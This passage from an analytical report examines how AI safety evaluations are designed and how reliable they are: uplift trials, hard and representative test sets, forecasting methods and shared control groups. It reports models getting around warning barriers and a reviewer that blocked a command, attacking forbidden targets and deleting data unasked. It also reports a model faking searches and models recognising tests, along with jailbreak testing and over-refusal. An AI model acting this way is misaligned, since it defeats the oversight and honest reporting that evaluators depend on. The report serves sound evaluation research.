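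The tasks probably explain much of the difference in results. On a written question, a novice can submit the model's answer, and 80.5% of novices with models reported getting direct answers to key questions. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with help from them. An uplift trial with such questions therefore largely measures whether people pass on what the model tells them. In a laboratory, people also have to carry out the instructions, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

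Long-Form Virology shows how one design choice can remove the measured uplift. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the published paper that described the method behind the task. This left less for a model to contribute, and the two groups scored about the same. The result is also uncertain because the researchers accidentally omitted part of the instructions to participants and some models refused. If the researchers had reported only this task, the study would have found no uplift.

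Models working alone generally outscored novices who used them, but Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone and an average of 10.7% across models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working with a person is especially valuable on less structured problems. Another possible explanation is that the exam's makers had removed questions that earlier models from the same companies could answer. This puts models working alone at a disadvantage, while a person can search the internet or notice an error. Some participants also found the exam's questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

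In the same study, 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic situations. That conclusion is too strong for the items used, because the Virology Capabilities Test excludes explicitly hazardous material, and its questions therefore give less cause for refusal than a request from someone planning an attack. Not mentioning a difficulty is also weaker evidence than reporting that there was none.

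### Whether tests should be harder

Ho and Berg found no published information on biological-risk evaluations from four of the eight AI companies they examined in June 2025. Question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the public tests had quickly become saturated. Of the three that companies used most, only the Virology Capabilities Test still left much room for higher scores. They considered it the most informative of the three because its questions deal with practical problems, while WMDP's often resemble a science quiz.

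They argue that a poor score on such a test is reassuring, since a model that can't answer the questions probably adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. A model could know everything in the test and still be of little use to an amateur who lacks equipment and practical skill. They nevertheless think Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the evidence could not rule out a serious risk. They add that reducing this uncertainty may require harder evaluations.

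The case for harder tests is strong when every model gets nearly full marks, and RAND's finding that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks adds to it. Making a test harder can strengthen the evidence that a model is dangerous, but it can also make a low score much less reassuring. A model that fails an easy test of basic laboratory knowledge is unlikely to help a novice much, whereas one that fails a test on which most specialists also fail might still help a novice with all the easier steps.

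Making test questions harder also does not close the gap between writing a correct answer and completing an experiment. Experts averaged only 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on it, but those models made no detectable difference to how many novices completed the core sequence. In a human trial, making the task harder would worsen the floor effect. A trial would be more useful if it kept the full sequence, added tasks that perhaps half of the control group can complete, and recorded progress at each step. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies to find realistic success rates, or longer trials that give people time to finish.

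The choice of task can also skew the results of laboratory trials. Ho and Berg note that a trial can overestimate the risk if its task is too simple or if it supplies equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and can underestimate the risk if it ends before a determined person would give up. Hong and colleagues' trial provided a fully equipped laboratory, which would have raised success rates in both groups, and ended after eight weeks, which would have lowered them.

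## Hard test sets compared with real usage

Written tests and laboratory trials can't measure how often people ask a model for harmful help, or how often they get it. The company that runs the model can estimate both from its conversation records. OpenAI has published such estimates for several models, along with their failure rates on hard test sets.

### How OpenAI's test sets became harder

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gave results on two sets of requests for forbidden content. The older, standard set was saturated, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing it. The newer set, the Production Benchmarks, was designed to be harder. Unlike the standard set, it also used conversations with several rounds of messages and replies, so a lower score could reflect the longer conversations as well as the requests.

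The GPT-5 card described the new conversations as representative of production data, meaning data from real usage. Later cards make the much narrower claim that they are representative of challenging examples from production data. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) already warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

The October 2025 addendum added two test sets, one on unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and one on users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August version of ChatGPT's default model failed 49.3% of the first set and 72.7% of the second. The October version failed 2.4% and 7.4%, reductions of 95% and 90%. On the eleven other sets, the largest reduction was 58%, and the failure rate for extremism rose slightly.

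Much of the gain on the new sets is probably real, because OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on these problems. But if the August model's failures helped determine which cases were included, the sets were biased against that model and not against the October one. OpenAI reported a 65% to 80% drop in responses that fell short in mental health conversations. The selection bias could explain why the hard sets showed a larger drop, although the two figures may also cover different conversations.

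### GPT-5.5's two harassment rates

GPT-5.5's failure rate was 17.8% on the hard harassment prompts, about 318 times the 0.056% that OpenAI estimated for turns in ordinary usage. This ratio doesn't measure how much harder the hard prompts are than ordinary requests for harassing content.

The main reason is that most turns in ordinary usage have nothing to do with harassment. Suppose that one turn in 100 gives the model an opportunity to produce harassing content. A violation rate of 0.056% of all turns would then be a failure rate of 5.6% on those turns, and the hard set's rate would be only about three times as high. If the share were one turn in 1,000, the failure rate on those turns would be 56%, and the hard set's prompts would be easier than the harassment requests that users send. OpenAI doesn't give the share, so readers can't tell from the factor of 318 how much difficulty the selection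 added.

The units also differ, because the hard-set score is a share of test conversations and the estimate is a share of turns. If every conversation had ten turns, and each turn had an independent 0.056% chance of a violation, about 0.56% of conversations would contain at least one. The two rates would then differ by a factor of about 32.

Labelling errors also affect the 0.056% estimate far more than the 17.8% figure. The estimate counts replies that an automatic grader would mark as potentially violating the policy. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, false alarms would make up almost a fifth of the estimate, but the same error rate would have no visible effect on the 17.8%.

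Misjudging one kind of item distorts the score more on a hard set. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on the hard hate prompts, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4, so the failure rate rose from 5.7% to 13.2%. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. These requests do not break its policies. If they account for the whole rise, misjudging 75 items in every 1,000 was enough to more than double the measured failure rate. OpenAI left the 0.868 in its table with a footnote and did not give a corrected score.

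False positives can also inflate rates measured on representative samples. After release, GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in about 39 of every 100,000 turns, according to OpenAI's graders. If the graders wrongly flagged translations in another 39 turns per 100,000, the measured rate would double.

### Hard-set rates and actual rates by category

Williams and colleagues published the rates that OpenAI's graders found in actual traffic after the release of GPT-5.4, along with the model's failure rates on the Production Benchmarks. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

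| Category | Failure rate on hard prompts | Violations per 100,000 turns in usage | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
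| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor converts the hard-set rates into actual ones. Violence has the second-highest failure rate on the hard prompts but ranks fifth in actual usage, where sexual content is by far the most common violation. The factor also changes over time within a category. GPT-5's factor for harassment was about 750. Dividing GPT-5.4's hard-set rate by that number would have given a prediction of 28 violations per 100,000 turns, less than half the actual figure.

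The extremism set did not predict changes in the failure rate in real usage. GPT-5 and the next three models in the series had no failures on the set, while their failure rates in usage were, in order, 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 turns. These rates come from small counts (4.6 per 100,000 is about 32 cases in the GPT-5.4 sample), but the last rise is too large to be due to chance. Developers can build a set from hard cases and still miss the requests that cause failures later.

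The extremism category also accounts for part of the hard prompts' poor record at predicting the direction of change. They predicted the direction correctly for 7 of the 13 large changes between models (the 54% mentioned earlier). Three of the six misses were in extremism, where the hard set showed no change because every model had a perfect score. Without those ties, the hard prompts were correct 7 times out of 10, which is still worse than OpenAI's estimates from representative conversations, which were correct for 12 of the 13. On the 14 smaller changes, however, the hard prompts were correct nine times and the representative estimates eight.

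A test set can give results close to those from real usage when its items resemble real user messages. For GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on a fixed set of messages that resembled real ones and could draw a bad response. The score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

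### How OpenAI estimates rates before release

A company can't observe a new model's behaviour in ordinary usage until people are using it. OpenAI gets around this by resampling old conversations, a method it now calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Remove identifying details from recent conversations with the current model, and choose user messages from them at random.
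2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have an AI grader label each new reply for every kind of misbehaviour on a fixed list.
5. Take the share of replies with a given label as the forecast for real usage, and check it after release with the same graders.

If graders flagged 112 of 200,000 replies, for example, the forecast would be 0.056%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.046% to 0.066%. For a behaviour this common, sampling error is therefore a minor problem compared with bias, which does not shrink as the sample grows.

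Some bias comes from the choice of conversations. The ChatGPT sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from programmers who connect to the models directly. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but they could lower the measured misuse rate, because someone planning a crime has good reason to use a temporary chat or refuse to share data.

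The users in these conversations were also responding to a different model. A user who got a refusal from the old model may have rephrased the request, and the new model sees the rephrased version even if it would have answered the first one. Because the method generates only one reply, it can't show what the user would have done next. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But that result covers misbehaviour in general, and determined attackers probably adapt more than other users do.

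In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI gives further reasons for caution: usage changes over time, as do its processing and grading systems, and it can't fully recreate the conditions in which a model works. It can measure the resulting error by having the old model respond again to its own past conversations. The rates should match those in the original traffic, but OpenAI found that they sometimes differed significantly, and it still calls the method experimental.

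### How well the forecasts matched real rates

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) included the first published forecast for a whole product. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate OpenAI's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. After release, OpenAI's graders found 63 per 100,000. OpenAI also ran an improved version of the method after the release, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. It forecast 37, so the improvement made this forecast less accurate.

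Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with actual rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three models. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, and forecasts and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to get when the rates span several orders of magnitude, because a method that only distinguished common kinds of misbehaviour from much rarer ones would also do fairly well.

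The forecasts were not clearly better than assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, resampling was more accurate than using the previous model's actual rate as the forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on larger changes, where it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Resampling did better than forecasts based on the hard prompts in six of nine categories. Williams and colleagues made the hard-prompt forecasts by fitting a line to the hard-set and actual rates of three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had zero failures on the hard set, which led to a forecast of 0.7 violations per 100,000 turns. Resampling predicted 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4. Resampling's overall advantage was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues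 do not treat it as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the hard-set forecasts after seeing the results.

The forecasts also tended to make GPT-5.4 look safer than it was. Of the 11 categories of forbidden content and harmful conversation, the forecast was too low in eight, too high in two and exact in one. Extremism was 3.5 times as common as predicted, and encouragement of emotional reliance was three times as common.

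The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real conditions, such as a different system for generating replies, which they have since fixed. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

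Such a bias matters less when comparing two models. If the simulation misses half of one kind of violation for both, the ratio of their rates is still correct. This may be why resampling predicted the direction of large changes well even when its rate estimates were poor.

Outside researchers can't get recent ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat data correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. An independent tester could therefore roughly check a company's claims, at least for ChatGPT, the source of the WildChat conversations.

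Models are also less likely to recognise resampled conversations as tests than conventional evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When OpenAI asked a model to tell tests from real usage, the model classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of resampled ones, and at least 98.9% of the items in each group of conventional evaluations. Test recognition is less of a concern for the Production Benchmarks, which come from real conversations and were not part of this comparison.

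### Hard and representative tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still includes the Production Benchmarks and the warning about average traffic. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the company's challenging requests as coming from real usage and from people who deliberately tried to provoke failures. OpenAI found that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across its safety evaluations. Unlike the GPT-5.5 card, the Astra card's section on harmful requests does not put an estimate for ordinary usage next to the hard-set results.

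Another test, which measures resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), gives Astra a clear advantage over older models because OpenAI used attacks that other AI models had developed against earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can be expected to refuse less often on these attacks. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, which checks whether Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style. But this attacker was also aimed at the older models, so using it does not remove their disadvantage.

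The card does have a representative sample for a different problem, misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against the wishes of the person using it. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees and had both models continue each one, while another AI model simulated the responses of outside systems. Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, and GPT-5.6 Sol was flagged 73 times. The difference is too large to be chance, though the plausible reduction is anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

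The card also includes hard tests of similar behaviour, with the models at their maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a forbidden target during very hard cyber tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated ordinary coding | 0.135% | 0.063% |

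Astra does better on all four tests, but the estimated reduction in misbehaviour ranges from about 50% to 100%. The tests cover different behaviours, so item selection explains only part of this range. For the first test, OpenAI picked the hardest cyber tasks, where a model has the most to gain from cheating. OpenAI warns that finding no attacks on these tasks does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

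A small change to a test item can affect the measured misuse rate as much as switching to a new model. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cyber tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out.

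The coding simulation was also less realistic for Astra than an earlier version had been for GPT-5.5. A judge shown pairs of real and simulated continuations mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time for Astra and 47.5% for GPT-5.5, where 50% would be chance. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model mentioned this, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This check can't exclude awareness that the models didn't put into words.

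### Misuse that is too rare to sample

Representative samples work for harassment because it happens dozens of times in every 100,000 turns. Serious misuse is far rarer. If one conversation in 10 million is a real attempt to get help with a biological weapon, a tester would need a sample of about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including one. Even if the tester measured all traffic perfectly, a model that helped every time would have a misuse rate of only 0.00001%, almost the same as a model that always refused.

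The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kinds. Assuming that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, they ruled out new kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of conversations. A behaviour just below that threshold would still occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

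A larger sample helps only if its conversations contain the relevant requests. New tools may also allow misuse that nobody could have attempted in the old conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the imbalance. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth checking.

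### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Another approach is to extrapolate from a small test to the much larger number of requests a model will receive after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, developed at Anthropic. The method relies on the fact that a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Each prompt therefore has some probability p of producing the harmful behaviour, even if no harmful answer appears in the test. The paper calls p the elicitation probability.

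The method estimates p for every prompt in a test sample, then looks only at the prompts with the highest values. It puts these on a new scale:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher ψ means a more dangerous prompt. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that covers events such as record floods, predicts that the upper tail of many distributions has a simple shape. Here it implies that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given ψ should fall roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The researchers fit that line to the most dangerous test prompts and extend it until the share is one in n, where n is the number of requests they expect after release. They then convert the ψ at that point back into a probability, which is their forecast for the most dangerous of the n requests.

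On this line, each hundredfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. The table shows a made-up example where the factor is one half.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one produces harm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 million | About 3% |

A tester who sent 1,000 prompts and read one answer to each would almost certainly see no harmful answers. Among 10 million prompts, though, the worst one would produce a harmful answer about 3% of the time, and an attacker who found it and sent it 100 times would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one.

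Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours including giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and taking actions to gain power. They checked forecasts from small samples against larger ones and found that the method could predict such behaviours across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of requests. This is good evidence that the tail is regular enough to extrapolate, at least when the small and large samples come from the same source.

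The forecasts are sensitive to the slope of the line, which depends on a handful of prompts. In the invented case, if each hundredfold increase after the first 1,000 prompts cut −log p by 40% instead of 50%, the worst of 10 million prompts would produce harm 0.7% of the time. With a cut of 60%, the figure would be 11%. A forecast can therefore help a developer judge whether to expect trouble and still be several times too high or too low.

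The method also requires probabilities that are too small to measure by counting harmful answers. When the harmful output is one specific text, a tester can calculate its probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word or part of a word. A broader behaviour, such as giving any usable instructions for a poison, can take too many forms for this calculation, and estimating a one-in-a-million chance by sampling would take millions of answers to a single prompt.

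*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a way to do this with fewer answers. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that resembles the original but gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by how much less likely the original was to write it. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 5% of the time and the original gives it once in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/50,000 of a harmful answer. The estimate will be too low if the original can give kinds of harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely gives.

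Neither method predicts which prompts people will send. Jones and colleagues' forecast applies to future requests that resemble the test sample, and the importance-sampling method estimates the risk for the prompt the tester supplies. An attacker who searches for weaknesses could find the worst one in far fewer than 10 million requests.

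## Control items and control groups used in several tests

A rate on harmful requests means little without a comparison. Testers may compare it with how often the model refuses harmless requests, or with an older model's rate, and an uplift trial needs a control group. Good comparisons are expensive, so testers sometimes reuse one in several tests, and an error in it affects every result that depends on it.

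Evaluators reuse test items and control groups in three ways. They can run one set of harmless prompts alongside several sets of harmful ones, so they don't have to write and check new prompts that look harmful but aren't. They can keep some items as anchors when they replace the rest of a test, so they don't have to run every old model on the new edition. And they can compare several groups of people, each using a different model, with one control group that has no model. Testing ten models this way takes 11 groups, instead of the 20 needed if each model had its own control group.

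### How a shared control links two results

Suppose researchers test two models in an uplift trial with one control group. M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the people using each model, and C is the control group's average, so the measured uplifts are M₁ − C and M₂ − C. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they vary together. Here it is

Cov(M₁ − C, M₂ − C) = Cov(M₁, M₂) − Cov(M₁, C) − Cov(M₂, C) + Var(C)

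The three groups consist of different people, so the chance errors in their averages are independent and the first three terms are zero. Only Var(C), the variance of the control group's average, remains. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

correlation = Var(C) / √[(Var(M₁) + Var(C)) × (Var(M₂) + Var(C))]

If all three group averages have the same variance v, the correlation between the two models' estimated effects is v/(2v), or 0.5. When the control group happens to do badly, both models look more helpful than they are, and when it happens to do well, both look less helpful.

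Sharing a control group matters most when several results agree. Suppose three models give no help, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant uplift by luck. All three would do so about once in 64,000 trials with separate control groups, but about once in 600 with a shared one. Sharing leaves the average number of false positives unchanged and slightly lowers the chance of at least one, from 7.3% to 6.3%. But false positives tend to occur together, so three positive results from a shared control group are much weaker evidence than three independent ones.

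Testing more models doesn't remove the error from a shared control group. If each group's mean score has variance v, the average uplift across ten models has a variance of 0.2v with separate control groups and 1.1v with a shared one, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared group's error. That error cancels when two models are compared, because subtracting one uplift from the other leaves only the difference between the mean scores of the groups that used the models, M₁ − M₂.

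Shared harmless prompts can link results even more closely. If a model refuses 3 of 250 harmless prompts and a developer reports this result beside three sets of harmful requests, all three tests show an over-refusal rate of 1.2%, but it was measured only once. Any gap in the prompts also affects all three tests. If none of the 250 prompts is about growing viruses, none of the tests will show that the model refuses virologists' questions, even if repeated.

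### One control group for two Claude models

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports a trial that compared both models with the same control group. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had one of the models with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group and 42% ± 11% for the Sonnet 4 group.

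Anthropic reported uplift as the ratio of a model group's score to the control group's, which gave 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. The table shows what the ratios would have been if the control group had scored differently.

| Control group's score | Uplift from Opus 4 | Uplift from Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 22.5% | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 25% (measured) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 1.4 |

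In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need stricter safeguards, but that Opus 4 was too close to the limit to rule out needing them. Opus 4 was well below the limit if the true control score was 30%, but exactly at the limit if the score was 22.5%.

Errors of this size would not be unusual. If the ± figures are standard deviations across participants, a control group of nine people has a standard error of about 4.3 points, and the error is larger under other interpretations of the figures. The control group's error also matters more in a ratio than in a difference, because 4.3 points is 17% of 25 but 7% of 63. Under these assumptions, the control group accounts for over 80% of the uncertainty in the two ratios, and the ratios have a correlation of about 0.8 instead of 0.5.

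The trial is still good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write plans. Its group scored 38 points more than the control group, and an error of 5 points would leave most of that gap. Opus 4's score of 63% was also 1.5 times Sonnet 4's 42%, and that ratio doesn't depend on the control group. The comparison between the models is weaker for another reason, because Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. The control group does leave it uncertain how close Opus 4 was to the limit.

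The control group's score also limits the uplift that a trial can show. Anthropic said in its analysis that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, but when the control group scores 25%, even a perfect score gives a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a raw uplift of 0.8, but if this means the difference between the scores, the largest possible value was 0.75. This ceiling effect was more severe in a small 2024 laboratory pilot described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). All eight participants, including those with only the internet, did surprisingly well on basic tasks, which left little room for a model to help.

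Readers can do these calculations because Anthropic published each group's score as well as the two ratios. Reporting the scores separately takes no extra work and lets others substitute a better control score if one becomes available.

No published study seems to have measured how often testers reuse controls in dangerous-capability tests, or how much error this has caused. There are also few trials to study. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) looked at seven AI developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic. Such trials seem to have continued. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a later virology trial compared groups using different models against a control group that scored 0.27 out of 1.

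### Larger control groups and joint analysis

The simplest way to reduce the shared error is to put more people in the control group than in any other. Suppose k groups of n people each use a different model, and a control group has m people. If scores vary equally in every group, the variance of each measured uplift is proportional to 1/n + 1/m. For a fixed total number of people, this is smallest when

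m = n√k

The control group should therefore be √m times as large as each model group, where m is the number of models. With four models and 60 people, this means 20 people in the control group and 10 in each model group, instead of 12 in every group. Compared with equal groups, this reduces the variance of each uplift estimate by 10% and the correlation between any two of them from 0.5 to 0.33. With only two models, as in the Claude trial, the variance would fall by just 3%.

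The same rule applies to prompts. A tester with four sets of 200 harmful requests could share about 400 harmless prompts among them. This assumes that harmless prompts cost as much as harmful ones and that results on them vary as much. Using more harmless prompts reduces only chance error and does not correct for prompts on the wrong subjects.

Comparing several models with one control group also raises the chance of at least one false positive. The common Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists this correction among the methods for a three-arm trial with 527 red teams, groups of testers who act as attackers. Dunnett's test is designed for several comparisons with one control. It accounts for the correlation between those comparisons, so it needs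 slightly less evidence for the same protection against false positives.

Dunnett's test requires only a slightly smaller difference than Bonferroni. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% in a large trial with equal groups, Bonferroni requires a difference of 2.24 standard errors with two models and 2.58 with five, while Dunnett's test requires 2.21 and 2.51. For any new causal claim, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005, which corresponds to 2.81 standard errors for a single comparison. None of these rules can show that a control group was unrepresentative. The best check for that is to repeat the comparison with new people.

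### Control groups that go out of date

Researchers sometimes reuse a control group's results to evaluate later models, which saves even more than sharing the group within one trial. Anthropic compared models' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons with answers it had collected in the summer of 2024 from novices, people with intermediate knowledge and experts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 (new) and Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts on 18 questions each, and Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 beat them on 17 each. If graders had marked the experts too harshly on five questions, each of the four models could have gained up to five undeserved wins. Anthropic considers these results unreliable because they depend on human grading.

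Much of the industry uses the experts' average score of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test as a control. Companies share the test through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Anthropic used 22.1% as its threshold of concern. If experts with more time would have scored 30%, every comparison with them overstates the models' advantage. The models with the largest leads, including Claude Mythos Preview at 57.4% (*Section 2*), would still outscore the experts after a correction, but a model at 25% would fall below them.

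A type of control group that was fair one year may be a poor one two years later. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, points out that search engines increasingly include AI and that AI has written a growing share of the content they find. Participants limited to the internet may therefore still get some help from AI. They can also use a commercial chatbot after hours, much more easily than control patients in a medical trial can get the experimental drug.

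Such help makes every model in the trial look less useful. If one in five people in the Claude control group had secretly used a model as good as Opus 4, and the others had averaged 25%, the group's average would have been about 33%. The uplift would have fallen to 1.9 for Opus 4 and 1.3 for Sonnet 4. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends monitoring whether participants follow the rules and keeping the model's version fixed during a trial. STREAM suggests blocking certain search engines or websites for the control group.

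Blocking AI in search results, however, changes what the comparison measures. A control group without any AI shows how much a model adds to the internet of a few years ago, while a group with ordinary search shows how much it adds to what people can already use. Comparing a new model with an old control group doesn't measure the second amount, and will probably overstate what the model adds.

Researchers can measure the added risk from a release more directly by comparing the new model with one that is already available. The trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3, an existing model, did. The trial had 20 participants and one major outlier, and the difference was not statistically significant. The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but the comparison alone can't support this, because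 two models that gave equally large uplift would also show no difference.

### Harmless prompts and the tendency to refuse

Harmless prompts can expose a model that refuses everything, and can also show whether a change in refusals reflects better judgment. Reynolds (2026) argues more generally in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* that a test scoring only "refused" or "answered" can't distinguish a safe model from an over-cautious, incapable or confused one.

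Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to give one response. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusals. H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and FA is the share of harmless ones that it refuses, or its over-refusal rate. From these they calculated two numbers:

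d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. A higher d′ (discriminability) means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. This is different from an item's discrimination in item response theory. A lower c (criterion) means the model refuses more readily. Three invented models show the difference between d′ and c.

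| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Cautious | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | About 0 | Very low |

The cautious model is no better than the balanced one at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it refuses more of both. It therefore fails to refuse only 2.3% of harmful requests, compared with 16% for the balanced model, and looks about seven times as safe. For the model that refuses everything, z would be infinite, so Gupta and Tanwisuth add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each count of requests.

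Researchers tested 13 models under 72 system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests, each at three levels of clarity with three wordings per level. The requests stayed the same throughout. Ten of the models received 600 harmful requests (400 from HarmBench and 200 from XSTest) and XSTest's 250 harmless ones.

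Discriminability (d′) varied widely across models, from 0.98 to 4.08, but the system prompts mostly changed the criterion (c). The average c was 0.55 under prompts that put answering first and 0.30 under prompts that put refusing first, and all 13 models changed in the same direction. Clearer instructions, with a default action for uncertain cases, lowered the average c from 0.51 to 0.36. The average d′ did not change significantly, staying between 2.35 and 2.41.

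The formulas can convert these averages back into rates. For a model with a d′ of 2.37, changing from answer-first to refuse-first prompts would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81%, and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. A tester who used only harmful requests would see the share of requests not refused fall by more than a quarter, and might conclude that the new prompt had improved the model's judgment.

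Gupta and Tanwisuth counted clarifying questions and safe partial help as non-refusals, so a non-refusal in their study was not necessarily harmful. Clarifying questions made up about a third of all responses. The labels are also imperfect. An AI judge assigned them, and a human who checked 105 responses from three leading models agreed with the judge on 69%.

The 250 harmless prompts serve as controls for both sets of harmful requests. They resemble XSTest's own unsafe prompts, but two-thirds of the harmful requests came from HarmBench. A model may be able to distinguish many of the HarmBench requests from the controls by subject or style, which would raise its d′. Using the same controls with SORRY-Bench would add little independent evidence, because SORRY-Bench overlaps heavily with HarmBench.

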